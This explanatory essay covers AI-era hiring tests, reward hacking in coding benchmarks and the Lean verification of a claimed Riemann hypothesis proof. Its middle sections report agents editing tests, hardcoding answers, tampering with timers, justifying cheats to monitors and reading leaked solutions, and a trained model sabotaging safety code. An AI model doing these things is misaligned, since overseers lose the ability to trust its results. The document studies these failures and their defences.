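### Two models overtake the candidates

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test could still be used to identify strong engineers, because the best candidates did much better than the model. Hume then tried an unreleased version of the next model, Claude Opus 4, which wrote a faster program than almost any human had written in four hours.

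The original problem had more depth than anyone could explore in that time, so the fix was simple. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version there, with cleaner code that already ran in 18,532 cycles. He added new features to the chip and removed its multiple cores, since Claude had already solved that part. The new version rewarded clever ideas more than debugging or writing a lot of code.

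He also cut the time limit to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding a free four-hour block and hiring was running weeks late. The shorter limit probably helped the AI. Hume reports that people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. If they needed the same hour under the old limit, their remaining time to work fell from three hours to one.

The second version lasted several months. Then Hume watched an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 reach the passing score in under an hour. It stopped there because it concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory could not deliver data any faster. Hume told it what cycle count was possible, and it found the trick that gets around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human result for that time. The candidate who set that result had relied heavily on Claude 4 and steered it. Because of Hume's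 hint, Opus 4.5 did not do this entirely on its own, but more rigorous trials confirmed that it could beat people within two hours.

Hume gives these scores for the chip in the second version. The "test setup" is Anthropic's internal system for giving a model extra computing power while it works on a problem.

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the test setup | 2,164 |
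| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the test setup | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours in the test setup | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the test setup | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved test setup | 1,363 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* made the stronger claim that the model had scored higher within the two hours than any human candidate. According to a footnote, this result was selected from many attempts. A candidate who simply asked Claude for a solution could expect a result closer to 1,790 cycles, which still matched the best person. With unlimited time, people were still ahead in January 2026. The fastest human solution took well under 1,363 cycles, although Hume does not give the figure.

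### The alternatives Hume rejected

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume doubted that Anthropic could enforce a ban, and he also objected to the idea because people at Anthropic still did important work while using AI. He thought a test should let candidates stand out under the same conditions.

Others suggested keeping the problem and passing only candidates who did substantially better than Claude alone. This follows from treating Claude's result as the floor, but Hume worried that Claude works too fast. A candidate who spent the first hour reading would always be trying to understand what Claude had already done, so the best strategy might be just to watch it work.

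Hume then tried a harder problem, based on one of the trickier optimisations he had done at Anthropic. The task was to rearrange a table of data on a chip without memory accesses holding each other up. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole calculation instead of the data, which had not occurred to Hume. He changed the problem to rule this out. Claude got stuck at first, but solved the new version when he gave it more time to think. Engineers have struggled with this kind of problem on many types of chip, so Claude had probably learned from plenty of examples.

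### What the puzzles measure

For the third version, Hume looked for problems that Claude would rarely have seen. He took the idea from the studio Zachtronics' programming games, in which players write programs with very few commands and almost no memory. In the new test, candidates get a tiny set of instructions and try to solve each puzzle with as few of them as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, which was of medium to high difficulty. Hume then wrote more puzzles and had colleagues who were less familiar with them check that they could still beat the model.

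Candidates can still use AI. The starter code only checks whether a solution is valid, so they have to decide how to find their mistakes. They can add a few lines that print what the program is doing, or ask an AI to build a proper debugging tool in a few minutes. According to Hume, the test measures this judgement as well as the ability to reason about an unfamiliar machine.

The new test is less realistic than the original, because few engineers will ever program a machine with so few instructions. The original resembled the job, which was a good reason to expect that people who did well on it would do well at work. Hume regrets the loss, but writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". He reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues has beaten every candidate so far. That is encouraging, but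 he gives no numbers, and the test was too new for anyone to compare scores with later job performance.

A realistic task is also more exposed to AI, because many engineers have done similar work and written about it, and models learn from what they wrote. Hume says performance engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. People still have a lot to contribute to this work, but an employer can hardly test those skills objectively in two hours with someone who has never seen the system.

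A longer trial can keep the realism. *A proposal* (2026), a post on the blog Seldo.com, describes companies that hire many interns and see who does well. Shopify expanded its internship programme from about 100 interns a year to more than 1,000. According to the post, this approach is slow, expensive and impractical for start-ups, and a company still needs a way to choose its interns.

### What has changed since January 2026

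Anthropic has not announced a fourth version of the test or withdrawn permission to use AI on it. The company's general rule was also unchanged at the end of October, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026).

However, the models have improved a great deal. Paradigm, an investment firm, runs a public leaderboard for the released test. Its page *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists a score of 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 in a single four-hour run, 27% fewer than Opus 4.5's best in Hume's table. This score doesn't show that newer models can solve the puzzles, which Hume designed to be unlike the original problem. But he checked the puzzles against Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has not published results for any later model, so it is not publicly known whether the third version still separates candidates.

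Rieseberg (2026), who is on a different team at Anthropic, writes in *Hunger beats tenure* that he stopped giving candidates coding interviews in October because they no longer helped him predict who would succeed. Claude had become better at the exercises, and his most effective engineers did well at work whether or not they were good at them. The change applies only to his own teams, although some reports presented it as company policy.

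According to TechSpot, Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement and is looking through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and empathy. But an employer that replaces a weakened test with a manager's impression may end up with something worse. *A proposal* cites research by Sackett and colleagues, who found that structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, predict job performance with a validity of 0.42, against 0.19 for unstructured conversations.

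### Other employers ban AI or watch people use it

Many employers have gone back to supervising hiring tests. TechSpot cites an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which 62.5% of those in the information sector required applicants to take formal skills tests. Around 70% had moved such tests to proctored or in-person sessions to keep AI out. Tests that exclude AI do not show how well someone works with it, which is how programmers now do much of their work.

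Other companies let candidates use AI while an interviewer watches. Canva, which makes design software, now expects many engineering candidates to use it, as Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. Meta has replaced one of its two onsite coding rounds with a version that includes AI. Google is piloting an interview in which candidates examine existing code with help from its Gemini model. According to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, interviewers assess how candidates instruct the AI, check its output and find bugs.

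An interviewer who watches candidates work can tell apart two whose finished code is identical. One may accept whatever the AI produces, while the other notices that it has misunderstood the problem. Hume's take-home test captures that difference only if it affects the score. But observed interviews take up an interviewer's time for every candidate, and Hume wrote a take-home test because that time was scarce. The interviewer's judgement is also more subjective than a cycle count.

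Employers that continue to use take-home tests will have to keep replacing them. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* calls this the "treadmill problem". After the company wrote a new take-home challenge, Opus 4.5 came out and solved it almost on the first attempt. Anthropic can at least try unreleased models on its test before candidates can use them.

### A good score from a newcomer, and a false one

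When Anthropic released the original problem, it invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a CV. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes opening the files and having no idea what the words meant. With an AI as a kind of teacher and no time limit, Tejo reached 1,474. An employer could take that score as evidence that Tejo learns quickly or that the AI did most of the work, and only a conversation or a second task could help decide between the two.

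The count can also be wrong. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, an engineer's analysis of the problem, remarks that the supplied test program is easy to cheat. On the day Hume's post appeared, Anthropic (2026) added warnings about cheating by language models to the released files, along with notes on how to verify a score properly. The test permits the use of AI, but not a program that gets a low count without doing the calculation.

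Paradigm's leaderboard has stricter checks. It runs each entry on nine fresh sets of random inputs and keeps the worst score, so tuning a program to one set gains nothing. It runs the entrant's code only to produce a list of instructions for the simulated chip. Separate, trusted code then executes the list and counts the cycles, which keeps the entrant's code away from the scoring.

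## Coding tasks graded by automatic tests

Paradigm's precautions against false cycle counts address a problem that arises whenever software grades code. An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files and running programs, over many steps. Agents now write more code than people can read, so developers rely on automatic tests. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer.

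Developers use these tests both to compare models and to train them. In a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, a task usually counts as solved if the agent's code passes every test. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and earns a reward when its code passes. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the rewarded attempts. If deleting a failing test earns the same reward as fixing the bug, the model may learn to delete tests. Getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task is called reward hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, describes it as a long-known problem that developers have to prevent by designing training tasks carefully.

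Suppose the task is to write a function that returns "true" for leap years and "false" for all other years. The agent can see four tests, for the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. It submits this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The function passes all four tests because 2000 and 2024 are the only leap years tested. But the agent has written the test answers into the code, so the function gives the wrong answer for 2028. A correct function would apply the rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The four tests are too few to distinguish the two functions.

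### Hidden tests and rare errors

The simplest remedy is to test the function on years the agent has not seen. There are 49 leap years from 1900 to 2099, and the function is correct for only two of them, so it is wrong for 47 of the 200 years. It has a 76.5% chance of passing one test on a random year from that range, but only about a 7% chance of passing ten.

If a program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, it passes one random test with probability 1 − e and n independent random tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The table shows this probability for 60 tests and the number of tests needed to reduce it to 5%.

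| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing 60 tests | Tests needed to cut the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5% | about 1 in 10 million | 12 |
| 5% | about 5% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 74% | 598 |
| one in a million | over 99.99% | about 3 million |

Hidden tests are therefore very good at exposing code that only imitates a solution, but poor at finding rare errors. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year fits the 0.5% row, because it is wrong for only one of the 200 years, 1900. Sixty random tests would probably miss that error, but a tester who knows the calendar would try 1900 first. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues choose the hidden tests in *SpecBench* with similar care. The tests agents can see exercise each feature of a program separately, and the hidden ones combine the features.

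The formula assumes that test inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use. A historian who needs the years 1700 and 1800 would get two wrong answers from the every-fourth-year function, and no test drawn from 1900 to 2099 could have revealed either error. The formula is also of little use against deliberate sabotage. A program that malfunctions on a single secret input will pass almost any number of random tests, but anyone who knows the input can trigger the fault at will.

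Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee too. If an agent submits ten different programs, each wrong on 5% of inputs, and each is run on 60 new tests, the chance that at least one passes all of its tests is about 38%. Reusing the same hidden tests can be worse, because the agent learns something from every failure. A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do when the inputs are unlimited.

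### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

On ordinary tasks, someone has to read a model's code and judge whether it exploits the tests, so exploits are hard to count. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need for this judgement by making the tests contradict the instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of its tests requires the function to return "false" for 7. A correct function fails that test, so code that passes must have broken the instructions.

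The researchers altered 103 self-contained programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real open-source projects from SWE-bench Verified. They used an AI model to create two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changed the expected answer in a single test, and the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers then ran the original human repair and an empty change against the altered tests, and discarded any task where either one passed.

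Agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and point out any logically flawed test. They could still read and edit the test files, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles.

Newer models still cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on samples of 100 impossible tasks, and each cheated on between 78% and 100% of the tasks. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because an impossible task cannot be passed honestly. They show what agents do when the instructions conflict with the tests, which also happens when a real test contains a mistake.

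The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests. Some wrote special cases for the inputs that the tests used, as in the leap-year function. Others counted how many times a test called their code and returned a different answer the second time. One test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created a kind of value that counts as equal to any text.

Models sometimes did this openly. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 working on a task in a machine-learning library. The model fixed the real bug, ran the tests and correctly worked out that one of them made no sense. It then reversed that test, although its instructions were to stop, and said so in its final summary. A developer who read the summary would have known about the change, but an automatic score would have recorded only a pass.

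### Editable, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the test files on the SWE-bench tasks.

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | 54% for GPT-5 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 (conflicting version) | Normal |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Opus 4.1 | About normal |
| Hidden | Near zero | Worse |

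The read-only rates appear only as bars in a chart, but the agents' methods allow a rough estimate. Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating on the conflicting tasks by editing tests. If read-only files stopped all of that, Opus 4.1's cheating rate would fall from 50% to about 10%. GPT-5 used each of the other three methods in more than 14% of its cheats, so at least 42% of its cheating would remain, which is about 23% of the tasks. Both estimates ignore the possibility that an agent that can no longer edit tests would switch to another method, the kind of displacement that criminologists know least about.

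Hiding the tests works against all four methods, because an agent cannot fit its code to an answer it has not seen. In the few attempts that still passed, the agents mostly seemed to have written code general enough to handle unexpected tests. However, hidden tests make cheating fail without showing whether an agent would have cheated. They also make honest work harder, since a visible test can clarify an ambiguous instruction and help a programmer find a mistake.

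The tests also have to run where the agent's code cannot interfere with them. Zhong and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the timing function and so falsified its score. Hiding the answers does not prevent this. The trusted part of a coding test includes the test files, the program that runs them, the clock if speed matters, and the people who keep the tests secret.

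Stricter instructions take much less work, but their effect was uneven. Like a university's traffic-light scheme, they set rules without making it harder to cheat. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under that same strict prompt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

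Letting agents end a task by submitting a short message asking for human help had a larger effect. Previously, they had to keep submitting after every failure, even when they had found that the task was impossible. With the new option, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly.

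### How many cheats the monitors caught

Since every pass on an impossible task is a cheat, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how well AI monitors detect cheating. They gave records of the agents' work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which caught 86–89% of the cheats on the LiveCodeBench puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks, where a change can affect several files in a large project, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

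Out of 100 successful cheats on the SWE-bench tasks, the better monitor would therefore miss 35 to 43, while hidden tests would have prevented nearly all 100. In some of the missed cases, the model gave a persuasive excuse. In one task, the model had to make a database tool stop relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct code, then reversed it after the test failed and justified the change as "backward compatibility", which the monitor accepted. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

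Detection did better in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that let agents edit test files or write test answers into their code. It compared an AI judge, hidden tests and a check for edited files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. EvilGenie also takes its problems from LiveCodeBench, so this result is consistent with the monitors' 86–89% on short puzzles. The results for hidden tests and monitors differ mainly on large projects. The monitors in *ImpossibleBench* were models from the first half of 2025, and a current model might do better on those projects.

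Monitors can also be used when hidden tests would take too much work to write, and they can describe what an agent did. Their false positives are harder to measure. Zhong and colleagues also ran monitors on ordinary SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench solutions, but they read some of the flagged solutions and found that most involved real cheating.

### Planted loopholes

Another way to avoid judging an agent's conduct afterwards is to plant a loophole and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) applies this method to a collection of text-based games. The researchers added a small simulated file system to each game and passed every action the agent took through software they controlled. In the single-player games, they planted either a file containing the solution or a bug in the game's code. In the two-player games, they planted a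 file that either revealed the opponent's instructions or let the agent insert text into what the opponent read.

The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, in runs of three games each. On average across the four loopholes, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of use, at 8.5% of runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 28.5%. Models exploited the bugs most often, in 35% of runs, and almost never tampered with the opponent's text. In longer runs of the word game Wordle, models often played several games before they first used the solution file, and then almost always used it again.

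In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni extended the method to Terminal Bench, a set of 89 practical computing tasks. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, made to look accidentally leaked, and installed software that logged whenever an agent opened or changed these files. Five agents did all the tasks under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent used the folder.

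| Agent's model | No warning | Told to avoid any unintended shortcut | Told of an unnamed information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
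| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic because a developer who knew about a leak would close it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models and raised it for Gemini. Specific prohibitions worked much better, but developers can write them only for loopholes they have already found, and the wording still leaves gaps. For example, when GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the programs inside.

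The log is near-certain evidence that an agent opened a file, but whether this was cheating depends on what the agent had reason to think was allowed. According to a note in the folder, the files were for validating the tasks. Roth and colleagues treat this as a sign to keep out, but the note did not forbid looking. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The no-warning column therefore includes both rule-breaking and behaviour that some employers would accept from a programmer who told them about it, so the later columns are better evidence of misconduct.

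A planted loophole gives clear evidence of only one kind of tampering. An agent that exploits a real weakness in a task but never opens the planted folder counts as honest. The measured rates are therefore a lower bound on reward hacking, as Roth and colleagues point out.

Restraint with one loophole also doesn't predict restraint with another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution in the games but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues also ran on impossible tasks, GLM-5.2 used the planted folder most and cheated on the impossible tasks least. A model that recognises a planted file as a trap might leave it alone and still exploit an accidental leak. The effect of difficulty also changes with the method. Agents used planted solutions more on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier ones.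 An agent can copy a leaked solution just as easily when the task is hard, but it may have to understand a complicated project before it can fool the project's tests.

### Permitting exploits during training

A model that learns to exploit tests in training may also start to misbehave more broadly. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to exploit tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned the exploits and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research.

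In other training runs, the researchers told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still learned to exploit them, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The researchers' explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to associate success with rule-breaking in general. When the instructions permit the exploit, using it breaks no rule, so the training does not strengthen that association.

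Anthropic's hiring test also permits what would otherwise be misconduct, but it was designed to measure something the permitted help could not supply. A coding model with permission to exploit its tests still produces code that does not work, so the developer needs better tests anyway. Giving permission limits the damage from loopholes nobody has found yet.

The permission in MacDiarmid's study was meant to change what the model would do later, on other tasks and without that permission. This doesn't conflict with the finding that strict prompts reduce cheating, because those prompts are meant to change what a model does on the current task.

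### Tests that reject correct code

A flawed test can also fail code that solves the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark from which Zhong and colleagues took their harder tasks. OpenAI had created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. Its tests, which the model does not see, come from the projects' own fixes.

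OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, which it chose because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That share applies only to the audited problems, but the 82 alone make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

Just over a third of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow because they required details the task never mentioned. One task asked models to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Another 19% had tests that were too broad. In one of these, the description covered only a missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two other bugs, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed.

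Hiding tests makes such flaws more harmful, since the agent then cannot discover unstated requirements. This may be one reason performance fell when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests. A flawed test does even more harm in training, because honest solutions that fail it earn no reward, while any exploit that passes it is still rewarded.

A model could also pass a flawed test because it had memorized the answer. The problems are public and their solutions have been on the internet for years, so keeping the tests secret does not help much. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the software's release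 notes.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. Some tests were again too strict, and others were so weak that they let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

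The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored 66–73%. At least 7 percentage points of the top score must therefore have come from broken tasks. A model might have passed a broken task because the test was weak, because it happened to guess an unstated requirement, or because it had memorized the answer.

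### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a sound test checks only part of what a programmer wants. METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project's shared code, to judge AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half. The changes came from agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, which are now well behind the best. METR also stresses that the agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer would have.

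Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to make the score reflect the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers wrote the criteria for judging changes to their projects. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by the independent research group Epoch AI, the grade depends on both hidden tests and a list of criteria. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, whether its style is clean and whether it follows the project's conventions. An agent that writes test answers into its code would have to meet criteria about the code itself as well as pass the hidden tests.

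The October version is harder. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, however well it does otherwise. The tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that alter 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the earlier version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Other models fell much further, including Gemini 4 Argon, which dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%. The new version therefore shows large differences between models that had scored similarly on the earlier one.

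These criteria bring back some of the judgement that automatic tests were supposed to remove. Two maintainers can disagree about whether a change is clean enough, and a grader has to decide whether each criterion applies. Relying on the result now also means trusting the maintainers' standards and whoever or whatever applies them. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. But the criteria describe more closely what a project needs, which is probably worth some loss of consistency for code that people will have to maintain for years.

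Graders can be tested too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, November 2026) contains 100 tasks collected from practising engineers. Before releasing a task, Pigott checked that the reference solution received full marks, and that both the untouched code and a change with no effect received zero. Nearly half of the tasks also have trial solutions that the grader must classify correctly. Some solve the problem in a different way, which exposes tests that are too narrow, while others are lazy or deliberately deceptive, which exposes tests that are too weak.

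In the leap-year example, a grader with only the four visible tests would fail this kind of trial if someone submitted the function that recognises 2000 and 2024. But the trial covers only the shortcuts its designer thought of, and more than half of Pigott's tasks lack these extra solutions. Pigott has also kept 76 of the 100 tasks private so that models cannot learn them in training. Outsiders can therefore inspect the graders for only the other 24 and have to trust Pigott for the rest.

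## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike a set of tests, a mathematical proof covers every case, and a program called a proof assistant can check each of its steps. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof, which he made with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. That is too much for anyone to read, but Lean's community certified the next day that the proof was correct.

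Mathematicians usually check proofs by reading them, and none of them has time to check every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Reading is also slow. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of a general form of the same hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

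### Statement, proof and kernel

A Lean theorem has two parts, a statement and a proof. Whoever wants the result fixes the statement, and then anyone or anything can write the proof. The earlier task of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051 looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem factors_8051 :
    -- Statement
    ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051
    -- Proof
    := ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
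```

The statement means that there are two whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The proof supplies 83 and 97, and `decide` makes Lean check by calculation that they meet the conditions. Someone who offers 1 and 8051 instead gets an error, because 1 is not greater than 1.

Lean can also check proofs of statements about infinitely many cases. Lean's website has a one-line proof that (x − 1)(1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ⁻¹) = xⁿ − 1 for every integer x and every whole number n. The proof uses induction, which means showing that the formula holds for n = 0 and that whenever it holds for one value of n, it also holds for the next.

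Most of Lean exists to help people write proofs. A command such as `decide` builds a long chain of elementary logical steps, and a much smaller program, the proof kernel, checks that each step follows the rules of Lean's logic. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the kernel is the trusted component that has to check every proof before anyone considers it valid. If a faulty command builds a faulty chain, the kernel rejects it. The kernel has no information about who wrote a proof or why, so its verdict is strictly an outcome check.

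*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. As a precaution, it classes all unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, so users don't need to work out whether a particular AI was trying to cheat.

### What Alpöge released

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the infinite sum

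ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Euler showed that the sum also equals a product over the prime numbers, and Riemann found that the positions of the zeros determine how the primes are distributed. If the hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

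Alpöge's release also proves the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code, shows 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than eight years to read all the lines.

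Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and the code, which has no comments. He had drafted a written version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. He also acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Ordinarily, a referee would probably have sent such a submission straight back.

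### The community's four criteria

Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers them in order.

**The statement is right.** Alpöge used the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean's users have built and reviewed. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined this statement carefully. The Lean code for other AI-written proofs often does not state the right theorem. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes on Xena that in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never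 claimed that it did.

**The code compiles.** Compiling means running Lean on every file and getting no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had done this by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and dozens of people later reported the same result. This takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox first, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

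**The code proves that statement.** A module can compile even if its theorem called `riemannHypothesis` proves something else, so volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the intended statement, using only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match.

**The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several others checked it. Programmers wrote the others separately, some in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the rest.

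In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded how far his own checks had got by 22:05 UTC on the first day. Comparator is one of the two matching tools, and nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche are extra kernels.

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | 16:43 |
| List the axioms that the five theorems use | Only Lean's three standard ones | Not given |
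| Compare Mathlib and related files with the official copies | All 8,700 identical | Not given |
| Lean's kernel, module by module | Accepted all | About 18:17 |
| nanoda, whole proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche, whole proof | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| con-leche, matching of statements | All five match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all | About 21:55 |
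| Comparator, complete run | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running | Unfinished |
| Lean's kernel, whole proof in one run | No verdict yet | Unfinished |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older copies of con-leche and a related kernel, con-ron, could not process one kind of definition in the proof and gave no verdict. No kernel found a faulty step in either case.

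Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model had helped to write the proof. Nobody has to trust that agent, because he published the logs, the proof in a form ready for checking, and the commands to repeat the work. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports similar checks on the University of Waterloo's computers, which finished on 21 November without errors. Rubinstein also used Claude Code and published the scripts.

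According to Maier, the slowest runs had still not finished on the morning of 22 November. They became much less important on 26 November, when, as Rubinstein reports, a complete run of Comparator with six kernels accepted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems in five hours.

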